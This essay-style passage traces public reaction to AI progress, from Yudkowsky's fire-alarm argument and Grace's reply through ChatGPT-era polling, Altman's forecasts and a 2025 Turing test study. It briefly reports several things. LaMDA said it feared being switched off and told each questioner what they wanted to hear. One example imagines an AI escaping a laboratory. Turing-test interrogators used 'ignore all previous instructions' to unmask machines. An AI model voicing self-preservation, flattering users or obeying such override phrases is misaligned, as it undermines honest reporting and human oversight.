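The last row is the most striking because the reporting rate is lower than independent decisions would produce. If each of three students had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke regardless of the others, the chance that none would report it is 0.25³, or about 1.6%, so someone should have reported it in about 98% of the groups. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their own worry and assume that others who look calm are calm.

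The students who hadn't reported the smoke gave a different account, saying they had decided it wasn't from a fire. Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, quotes their account in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), a long reply to Yudkowsky. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. They may have been fooling themselves, but fear of looking scared can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who heard someone having a seizure in another room were slower to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though nobody could see how they reacted.

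The bystander effect has held up fairly well. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review in which people on their own helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people on their own helped, compared with less than 53% of those in groups. Later experiments found that the effect also depends on who the others are. Women who watched footage of a man attacking a woman said they would be more likely to step in if they were with other women, but less likely if they were with men.

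The result from three students in a room may not apply to a whole society. The students had six minutes and no newspapers or leaders, whereas a society has years to discuss a danger and many people whose job is to warn of dangers. But people probably misjudge each other's opinions in both settings. Law and Syropoulos (2025), in *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations*, found that Americans underestimate how much other Americans care about future generations.

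People may make the opposite error about AI. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey of 309 people and three smaller experiments in which participants consistently underestimated how positively others felt about AI. This made them less willing to use it. If that is common, some people keep quiet about AI because they like it and think others don't, so a public that seems calm is not necessarily hiding fear.

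### Why a milestone would not do

Yudkowsky then argues that no event in AI could do what a fire alarm does. Even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Everyone else knew less and was more surprised. Yudkowsky picked examples in which the invention came sooner than expected, so they can't show that AGI was near in 2017. He admits that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, but argues that the two situations feel the same to the people in them.

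In the comments on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one reader compared the wait for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up, so even a perfect forecaster would give no warning.

Expert forecasts were not much of an alarm either, because they depended heavily on how the question was worded. Yudkowsky cites Grace and colleagues' survey of 352 AI researchers. Those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of even odds within 121 years. Those asked about every task gave even odds within 44 years. Yudkowsky concludes that the researchers had no model behind their numbers. A commenter suggested a less damning explanation, that the first group had already given dates for a series of particular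 jobs and felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still.

Milestones may also fail as alarms because people can conclude from a machine's success that the task never needed general intelligence, as happened with chess. Yudkowsky adds that the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had overestimated most. After any milestone, a sensible person can therefore say that it only shows the task was easy, and nobody can be sure they are wrong. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, art and the Turing test among the proposed signs that AI has since passed without convincing most people that AGI was imminent.

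Yudkowsky wrote that if the wider public panicked, the panic would be "set off by a Hollywood movie", concern relatively trivial dangers and coincide with real progress only by accident. The one exception he made was that a running AGI might itself be the alarm. But this helps only if people agree that the system is AGI. If they dispute it, as they did in 2026, his argument about milestones applies to AGI as well.

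### Grace's reply

Grace had no firm view on whether an alarm for AGI would come, but she doubted that people need one, partly because they don't reliably respond to real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting among actors doesn't leave even when a smoke alarm rings. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for instructions, then leave promptly when someone in a vest orders them out. This evidence is thin, but it is enough to show that the sound of an alarm alone doesn't free people from embarrassment.

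Grace suspected that when alarms do work, it is often because an authority has decided beforehand that people must leave. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly pointed out that schools drill children to respond to alarms. So a fire alarm is something people build, and it is a mistake to look for one among AI's achievements. Grace thought a warning from Stephen Hawking was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because someone respected had taken responsibility for judging the danger.

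In her experience, a group escapes when concern builds gradually. Someone casually asks whether anyone can smell something, someone else says yes, and a third person gets up to look. Each remark makes the next one less embarrassing. In one of her historical examples, a few scientists worried about the ozone layer, the US National Academy of Sciences published a report in 1976, and bans on the responsible chemicals followed. In another, a few researchers raised concerns about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and eventually got a conference on the risks, though other scientists opposed them until the end. Climate change and Covid also led to a great deal of caution, though there was never a moment when everyone agreed.

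Grace says she knows some of these cases only slightly. They show that institutions can act on ambiguous evidence, but they show less about the wider public. Scientists started the debate about recombinant DNA and held the conference themselves. Warnings about climate change had been growing for decades by 2009, yet hardly anyone named it that year in answer to Gallup's wording of the question. Covid did preoccupy most people, but the disease was killing people at the time.

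The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in 1978 that shows how easily an escalation can stall. Suppose each of 100 people will speak up once a certain number of others have. If these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person prompts the second, who prompts the third, until all 100 have spoken. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first person speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. The two crowds are almost equally worried, so a survey of their private concern would barely distinguish them. Grace's optimism and Yudkowsky's pessimism are therefore both compatible with the same psychology.

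### Gradual and sudden progress

The time available for an escalation depends on how fast AI improves. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher who used to work at OpenAI, defined progress as gradual if world economic output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output normally grows by about 3% a year and takes some 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so in Christiano's view people would live through several years of growth at about six times the usual rate before the most extreme changes came. Yudkowsky expected much less warning. In his 2017 essay he gave serious weight to a future in which outsiders see little until an event like Hiroshima.

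If progress is sudden, the economy will look ordinary beforehand, and people will see only a series of demonstrations that experts argue about. Public concern will probably stay low and then jump, as concern about terrorism did in September 2001. The jump might come too late to affect anything, and it will not come while a developer keeps its system secret.

People should notice gradual progress earlier, through changes in their jobs and bills, but they might never connect those changes with the term "AGI". The change might also be too smooth to make news. If some measure of AI's ability doubled every year, it would rise by only about 1.3% a week (2^(1/52) ≈ 1.013). Weekly users would hardly see a difference, but someone who came back after a year would see a large one. In Gallup's monthly figures, sudden progress should appear as a step and gradual progress as a slope, possibly a shallow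 one. A flat line could mean either that sudden progress hasn't happened yet or that people have got used to gradual progress.

AI can also reach full human ability abruptly even if each of its abilities improves gradually. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined that full human ability requires three traits, A, B and C, which AI acquires one at a time. By the time it reaches human level at C, it has been improving at A and B for years and is far better at them than any person. Until then, critics can correctly say that it still lacks C. The public could spend years with machines that are superhuman in some respects, learn to discount them because of what they can't do, and have little warning before the machines acquire the last trait.

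### Waiting for an accident

Some people expect that an accident would alarm the public even if milestones in AI progress did not. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* calls such an accident a "warning shot" and gives the example of an AI that tries to break out of a laboratory. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an "AI Chernobyl", such as an AI virus attacking a nuclear power station, would immediately change public attitudes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opposing views about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes the related argument that people are complacent because no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

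There are good reasons for this expectation. A disaster has victims and pictures, so people don't need a theory of intelligence to understand it. They also see the same news at the same time and know that others have seen it, which gives them the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thought was missing. Downs's second stage often begins with such an event, as it did with the September 11 attacks.

Yudkowsky disagreed, citing what he called the law of continued failure. He argued that a country incompetent enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit number won't suddenly become competent when a hundred million of those numbers leak. This is a useful warning, but too strong as a law, because disasters sometimes do change policy, depending on a country's politics. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Italy voted against nuclear power in a referendum and closed its reactors, while France kept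 building them.

People may also struggle to agree that an accident was AI's fault. Nobody doubted that Chernobyl was a nuclear accident, but if an AI agent damages a hospital's computers, people can blame the user, the developer or the hospital's security. The security incidents of 2026 later tested this expectation.

The public's reaction probably depends on the kind of harm too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. An accident that hurt a few children might therefore move the public more than a narrowly avoided catastrophe, although survey responses are only a rough guide to what people would do after a real disaster.

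### The engineer who believed LaMDA

On June 11, 2022, The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed one of the company's AI systems was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. Sentience is different from AGI, since a dog is presumably sentient but can't do most people's jobs. Still, the public was now hearing claims of a machine with a mind from someone who worked at a leading AI company.

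The system, LaMDA, was a language model, a program that produces likely continuations of text. Google had designed it for conversation, and Lemoine had been checking it for hateful or discriminatory language. Its replies to him included statements that it was afraid of being turned off and that this would be like death. He took his concerns to executives, who rejected them, and then to people outside the company. Google put him on paid leave.

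Lemoine published a transcript edited together from several sessions. In it, he told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and it agreed that it was a person. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine replied that LaMDA was telling her what she wanted to hear, which could also explain well why it had agreed with him.

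AI researchers overwhelmingly rejected Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had drawn such sweeping conclusions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the idea "nonsense on stilts". Emily Bender said that people had not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind machine-written text. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead Google's work on AI ethics, wrote that they had warned the company about this illusion. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the executives who dismissed Lemoine's evidence, had described in The Economist days earlier how he felt the ground shift under his feet as he talked to LaMDA.

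Some philosophers thought Lemoine was probably wrong but had asked a reasonable question. In November 2022 David Chalmers, one of the best-known philosophers of consciousness, gave a lecture at a major AI conference on whether language models could be conscious. He put the chance that existing models were conscious at under 10%, but took seriously the possibility that their successors would be within a decade.

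By then, general news outlets had long since stopped covering the story. Newspapers and broadcasters around the world had reported Lemoine's claim within days, usually alongside Google's denial. Most of the coverage came in June, and it picked up again briefly when Google fired him on July 22. That summer, Americans were also following news of inflation, which reached 9.1%, and the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion.

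Losing interest was a reasonable response, so it does not show that the public was indifferent. People had heard one engineer, Lemoine, raise an alarm and almost every expert tell them to ignore it. They also could not easily check his claim, because Google had not opened LaMDA to the public and most readers had only his edited transcript.

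## ChatGPT and the first mass attention, 2022 to 2023

On November 30, 2022, four months after Google fired Lemoine, OpenAI put a chatbot called ChatGPT on the web as a free "research preview". Anyone with an internet connection could now have the kind of conversation that had persuaded him. OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, a model from earlier that year, and compared their answers. When a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506.

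Neither OpenAI nor the trade press expected ChatGPT to be a sensation. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* called it an "early demo" and covered it alongside another new model. Within weeks, tens of millions of people were using ChatGPT.

### Why this chatbot reached the public

The people who built ChatGPT did not think they had made a major technical advance. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, about three months after the launch. ChatGPT descended from GPT-3, a 2020 model, and Jan Leike said that software developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, said that standard benchmarks showed little difference between ChatGPT and its predecessors, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Leike said the team did not understand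 why it had become so popular.

The way OpenAI trained ChatGPT to reply partly explains the attention it received. On its own, a language model only continues a text. OpenAI's trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The trainers then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model that predicted which reply a person would prefer, and adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that scored well. The company had trained InstructGPT in much the same way, but the added conversations made ChatGPT better at inferring what people wanted. People could also correct it in their next message.

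Other companies had similar chatbots but had not released them to the public. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, DeepMind had decided against releasing its chatbot Sparrow for security reasons, and Google was still testing LaMDA.

ChatGPT was free, but that can't fully explain the attention it received. Since late 2021, people in most rich countries had been able to open a developer account with OpenAI and get some free credit, but few outside the industry did. ChatGPT also required no technical knowledge, and people could try it on their own emails or homework. They could judge a wedding speech for themselves, whereas most viewers of AlphaGo's match needed a commentator to tell them that a move was brilliant. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which uses records of households' web browsing, finds that ChatGPT spread quickly,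 particularly outside the workplace.

### How many people used it

The best early figures come from OpenAI's own records, which *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed. More than a million people had registered by December 5, 2022, five days after the launch.

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's early growth, 100 million monthly users by January 2023, is an estimate by the investment bank UBS. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports that UBS used web traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb and called the growth the fastest it had seen in a consumer internet app. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram two and a half years. ITIF's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok’s or Instagram’s* (2023) gives UBS's estimate for the end of December as 57 million.

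These estimates count visitors to a website, not accounts. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) describes the same 123 million people first as unique visitors and then as active users. Someone who looked at the site once counts as much as someone who used it every day. UBS also estimated an average of 13 million visitors a day in January, or about 400 million daily visits over the month. If 100 million people visited that month, each came on about four days on average. Many of them were presumably just trying it out.

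By November 2023 OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly users, a stricter measure than monthly users. According to Chatterji and colleagues, about 80% of active users in the first few months whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names, so the early users were not a cross-section of the public.

### How long the attention lasted

Chatterji and colleagues also found that total use by the first group of people to sign up declined somewhat during 2023, as one would expect when a novelty wears off, and began to grow again only in late 2024. New users more than made up for the decline. Similarweb estimated that visits to the site fell by about a fifth between May and August 2023, when many students were on holiday. Visits then recovered to near their peak, according to an October Similarweb report cited in IBKR Campus' *ChatGPT’s One-Year Anniversary* (2023).

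Searches followed a similar path. A Google Trends chart in *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) shows search interest in "ChatGPT" still rising about a year after the launch. But many people reach a website by typing its name into Google, so some of these searches were made to use the product and are weak evidence of curiosity about it.

There is less evidence about news coverage. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo of headlines in major newspapers. They found more coverage of AI after ChatGPT's launch than before it, and a more negative tone. A before-and-after comparison can't show how quickly the coverage faded.

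Use of ChatGPT was about as high a year after the launch as it had ever been, and it kept growing, unlike the response to a famous singer's death, which soon fades. *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, puts the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion in autumn 2026.

Many Americans had still not heard of ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. In March, 58% of American adults had heard of it and 14% had used it, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT*, which draws on a survey of more than 10,000 people. Some of this awareness was shallow. PRsay's *Most Americans Know of ChatGPT, but Few Have Tried It, Surveys Find* (2023) reports that 18% had heard a lot about it, 39% a little and 42% nothing at all. In the same months, ChatGPT was the main topic of conversation in the technology industry. Pew Research Center's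 *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* (2023) shows that most adults had not tried it by that summer, and that few expected it to have a major effect on their own job.

### The letter, the hearing and the statement

People who had worried about advanced AI for years now had an audience. On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably more capable model. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The first thousand or so signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's neural networks. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Bender and Gebru objected that it distracted from the harm AI was already doing. No major laboratory announced a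 pause.

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a recording of a software clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

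These public warnings from respected people were close to Grace's idea of a fire alarm, and governments responded fairly quickly. By early November President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and Britain had held an international summit on its risks.

The effect on public opinion is harder to find. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on April 3 how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were "very" concerned and 27% "somewhat", a total of 46%. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on November 20, the total was 43%, and the share who were not concerned at all had risen from 17% to 23%. The hearing and the statement on extinction came between the two polls, and any rise in concern they caused had faded by November. The pause letter came out before the first poll, so these figures can't show its effect.

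An experiment gives a rough idea of the letter's power to persuade. In a second April poll, of 1,000 citizens, YouGov randomly assigned people to three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development:

- 57% supported a pause when the question gave no arguments.
- 61% did when it mentioned the letter, its thousand signatories and their fears.
- 60% did when it also mentioned what critics of the letter thought.

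With about 330 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of seven points, so the four-point gap for the letter may be due to chance. People seem to have supported a pause whether or not they were told who else supported it.

Support had been higher, at 69%, when YouGov used the second wording on April 3. The letter was more recent news then, but respondents had also just been asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, so it is unclear which made the difference. AI Impacts, a research group, lists other polls from 2023 in which support ranged from 49% for a "legally enforced" pause to 80%. It warns that several of the organisations behind such polls may have agendas. Opposition never exceeded 25% in any of these versions, so it is fairly safe to conclude that a majority or near-majority was in favour.

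Answers to a broader question changed much more. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, 38% of Americans told Pew they felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share rose to 52% by August 2023 and was still about 50% in 2025. This is the best evidence that the events of 2023 had a lasting effect on opinion, though nobody knows how much of the effect came from the warnings and how much from ChatGPT itself.

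Americans were already wary of AI before ChatGPT. In surveys by GovAI, an Oxford-based research centre, 83% of Americans agreed in 2018 that AI requires careful management, and 91% did in 2023.

### How wording changed the share who worried

Some people who followed AI risk took the 46% in YouGov's first poll as proof that Yudkowsky had been wrong and the fire alarm had rung. Others replied that people will answer poll questions even about subjects they have never thought about, and that such answers don't affect how they vote.

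YouGov's first poll was flawed because respondents read the letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity" just before the question about extinction. YouGov fixed this in its second poll by first asking about human extinction in general, listing AI among nine possible causes, and asking about the pause later. The result was again 46%, so the order of the questions did not explain the first result.

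But the second poll gave other reasons for doubt. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter worried about an alien invasion. Only 43% had said they were concerned about the end of the human race when the question named no cause, even though anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also worry that humanity will end. Naming a cause evidently produces some of the concern.

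Another objection is that "concerned about the possibility" is ambiguous. People might say they are very concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made this criticism and separately asked 2,444 American adults, in an online survey that April, how likely AI was to cause human extinction within ten years. Nine percent thought it at least moderately likely.

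At the other extreme, about three in four registered voters in a YouGov survey that summer thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to *Poll* (2023), a short report from the Miami radio station WIOD.

| Poll in 2023 | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WIOD, on a YouGov poll of registered voters | Whether AI could someday threaten humanity's existence | 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said yes |
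| YouGov, 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 1,000 citizens | Likelihood that AI will end the human race | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, same adults | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
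| Rethink Priorities, same adults | The likeliest cause of extinction, from a list | 4% chose AI |

The ambiguity of "concerned" seems to explain little of the gap between 46% and 9%, because YouGov got almost the same result when it asked about likelihood. The time limit probably explains more of it. Many people apparently thought AI might destroy humanity at some point, but not soon enough to affect them. The two organisations used different samples and answer scales, so the comparison is approximate.

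Answers to questions about benefits depended just as much on the wording and the choices offered. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked 805 adults about "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities avoided that description and offered more answer choices, and 48% of its respondents expected more good than harm.

The most useful evidence on whether AI preoccupied people comes from a Rethink Priorities survey, which asked how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. In response, 72% said "a little" or "not at all". The survey did not ask about other subjects, so we can't tell whether people worried more about, say, their rent. Most American workers were also unworried about losing their jobs to AI. In May 2023, 24% were concerned that it might make their job obsolete and 55% were not concerned at all, according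 to a table of past results in Quinnipiac (2026).

In YouGov's second poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI could end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain part of this difference, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65.

### AGI or a product

Most of the attention in 2023 went to ChatGPT, and probably little of it went to AGI. On the Google Trends chart, searches for large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are a tiny fraction of searches for ChatGPT itself. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* found that even people who tried a rival chatbot had mostly tried ChatGPT first.

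One survey probably overstates how many Americans knew of artificial general intelligence in 2023. *AI Users Support a Pause As Singularity Fears Ramp Up* reported that three in five of 2,203 American adults said in early April that they had seen, read or heard at least something about it. Many respondents probably took the term to mean AI in general, since only 58% had heard of ChatGPT a few weeks earlier, and a technical term is unlikely to have been as well known as the most talked-about product of the year.

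People found the idea behind the term plausible, but it did not trouble them much. Rethink Priorities estimated that 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. But when Gallup asked an open-ended question about the country's most important problem in 2023, few people named technology of any kind, while many named the government or inflation.

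ChatGPT drew lasting attention, and general unease about AI rose and stayed higher, but AGI did not become a public concern. The episode is also a weaker test of how people respond to a leap in AI than it appears, because much of the leap in ability had come with GPT-3 in 2020, when hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. Mainly access changed in November 2022. If AGI arrived as an update to a chatbot that people already used, they would have access from the first day, but without the novelty of a first conversation with a machine, which is probably what made so many of them pay attention in 2022.

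## The prediction that AGI would pass with little notice, 2024 to 2025

Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI had set off the excitement of 2022, came to expect a much smaller reaction to AGI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he predicted that when AGI arrived, "the world will freak out for two weeks" and people would then go back to their own affairs. He also said that AGI would change the world, and jobs, "much less than we all think". VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI* contrasts this with a post he had written for OpenAI's blog eleven months earlier, which warned that a superintelligent AGI with the wrong goals could do "grievous harm to the world".

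He repeated the forecast for two years, though not always in the same form:

- In November 2024 he imagined people saying, five years later, that "the AGI moment came and went". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'* reports that he expected "totally crazy" technical progress but "surprisingly little" change in society.
- On December 4, 2024, at The New York Times' DealBook Summit, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Alex Heath of The Verge took this as an attempt to lower expectations.
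- In March 2025 he compared AGI to the transistor in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. In another interview from around that time he said he could believe that "we can launch the first AGI and no one cares that much".
- In October 2025 he told the venture capital firm a16z that AGI would "go whooshing by", according to the transcript in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*.
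- In December 2025 he moved to the past tense. He proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and turn to superintelligence, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*.

These remarks contain three separate predictions. "No one cares that much" means that people would hardly notice AGI. A two-week freak-out means that they would notice it and then lose interest. "Matter much less" means that their lives would stay roughly the same, however closely they followed the news. Counts of searches and news stories could refute the first two predictions, but refuting the third would require figures on jobs, wages and growth.

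Altman also qualified his prediction that AGI would change little. In December 2025 he said AGI had not changed the world much, then added "or it will in the long term". He had told Stratechery that AI would seep through the economy "little by little and then faster and faster", which suggests he expected the larger effects to come later. He told a16z that he still expected "some really strange or scary moments". He was mostly predicting that AGI would arrive uneventfully, and said much less about the decade after it.

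His reasons were that AI improves a bit with each model and that people adapt quickly. He told Stratechery that a few of OpenAI's releases had made the world "melt down", and that two weeks later everyone wanted to know where the next version was.

### What OpenAI stood to gain

Critics noticed that OpenAI would benefit from an unremarkable AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, Microsoft became the preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to anything from that point on. Willison (2026) traces the wording of this arrangement over seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

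On stage in Davos, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, raised the clause with Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. She pointed out that their commercial terms would lapse once OpenAI's board decided it had reached AGI. Altman answered that the board would need "a time to sit down". When she asked whether they worried that a future board might suddenly announce AGI, he joked about his own firing, saying he believed in "learning lessons early".

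Two days after the DealBook interview, Reuters' *OpenAI aims to attract more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was discussing whether to drop the clause. Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* says that many analysts thought Altman was playing down AGI to get out of the exclusive partnership. Declaring AGI would have cut off Microsoft's access to it, and a modest AGI is easier to declare than a world-changing one.

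But the talks suggest nearly the opposite motive. OpenAI wanted more investment, and few investors like a contract that voids their rights if the company succeeds. Dropping that clause would be easier if everyone thought of AGI as just another product. Altman's forecast would have helped OpenAI with either plan, so we can't infer from it which one he had in mind.

The clause survived until 2026. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, which left the decision with the two firms that had the most money at stake. In April 2026 the companies agreed on payments that would continue regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, and Willison concluded that the clause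 had ended.

Other critics suspected a political motive: OpenAI was telling investors that it would soon transform the world, while telling voters and governments that life would go on as usual, in order to raise money and avoid regulation. This is possible, but anyone raising billions of dollars also has a strong incentive to exaggerate, and Altman was publicly playing down the effects of AGI. A self-interested forecast can also be right. The economist Tyler Cowen, who was not a party to the contract, had reached much the same view as Altman.

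### The transistor comparison

Altman compared AGI to the transistor, the tiny switch inside every computer chip, because he expected AGI to be cheap, plentiful and part of nearly everything. He said it would not by itself set one company apart from another. When asked whether a website with a billion daily users or the most advanced model would be worth more in five years, he picked the website.

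Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found this bizarre. He argued that the comparison treats AGI as a commodity of one fixed quality, when even among humans it matters a great deal which one you hire. He also asked how AGI could spread into everything and leave the world looking much the same. He thought Altman could be right only if AI leveled off near human ability, and he saw no reason to expect that. Altman had not said that AI would level off; Mowshowitz inferred it, though it is hard to see how else the most advanced model could be worth less than a popular website.

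Mowshowitz mostly disputed the prediction about consequences. He granted that the first AGI-level product, perhaps a new research tool, might come out without most people noticing or caring much at first. He thought they could keep ignoring it until it was too late to act.

The transistor is a good precedent for an AGI that people overlook. When Bell Labs demonstrated it to the press in 1948, The New York Times put the news at the end of its radio column on page 46, and hardly anyone outside electronics noticed. The device then changed nearly every industry, so it is a poor precedent for an AGI that matters little.

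Some economists have a better argument that the consequences would be small. Suppose people spend half their money on product A, where AI raises productivity by 50% a year, and half on product B, where productivity rises by 10%. Average growth is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. But A keeps getting cheaper and people want only so much of it, so its share of spending falls. Once that share reaches a tenth, average growth is down to 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%, and it keeps falling towards 10%. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Dietrich Vollrath has used it to question forecasts of explosive growth from AI, and Ben Jones points to farming, which fell from about half of the American economy to a couple of percent, largely because farmers became so productive.

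The usual reply is that a medieval farmer could have used the same reasoning to conclude that growth of 3% a year was impossible. The argument also depends on some important part of the economy being hard to automate, and an AI that could do nearly all work would leave few such parts. So the argument works well for an AI that is very good at some jobs and useless at others, but much less well for AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

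### The Turing test as a precedent

Altman's favourite evidence that people would react little to AGI was how they had reacted to a machine passing the Turing test. He told a16z that passing the test had seemed impossibly far away for decades, and that when a machine did it, the world "freaked out for like a week, two weeks" and then went on as before.

He was already using this example in November 2024, when no machine had passed the standard version of the test, which has two hidden partners. In an easier version with only one partner, people had taken GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. In the standard version, interrogators had correctly identified older language models as machines more than 90% of the time.

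Jones and Bergen (2025) describe the first convincing pass in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. An interrogator chatted with two hidden partners on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which one was human, how sure they were and why. Each participant played eight games, some as the interrogator and some as the human partner. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

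The machines were two recent language models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The older GPT-4o and a version of ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, were included for comparison. In some games GPT-4.5 and Llama got only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. In others they also got the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, rarely writes more than five words and doesn't know very much. The software delayed each reply to imitate the time a person takes to type.

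| Machine | Prolific | Students | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 25% | 17% | 21% |

Each percentage is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored well above that in both groups, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people.

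Jones and Bergen required a machine to do about as well as a human. Turing forecast that by 2000 a machine would fool at least 30% of interrogators, and GPT-4.5 did so across all games even without the persona. The result is limited because the interrogators got no extra pay for being right and did not take part as trained experts. Those who said something strange, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, caught the machine most often, but few tried this.

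Interrogators asked the kind of question Turing had imagined, about knowledge or reasoning, in only about one game in eight. Most made small talk, and one of the more reliable signs of a human was that the partner didn't know something. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. People had evidently got used to machines that know things and stopped treating knowledge as a sign of a human mind. This resembles the AI effect, except that the interrogators were not defending a theory about intelligence.

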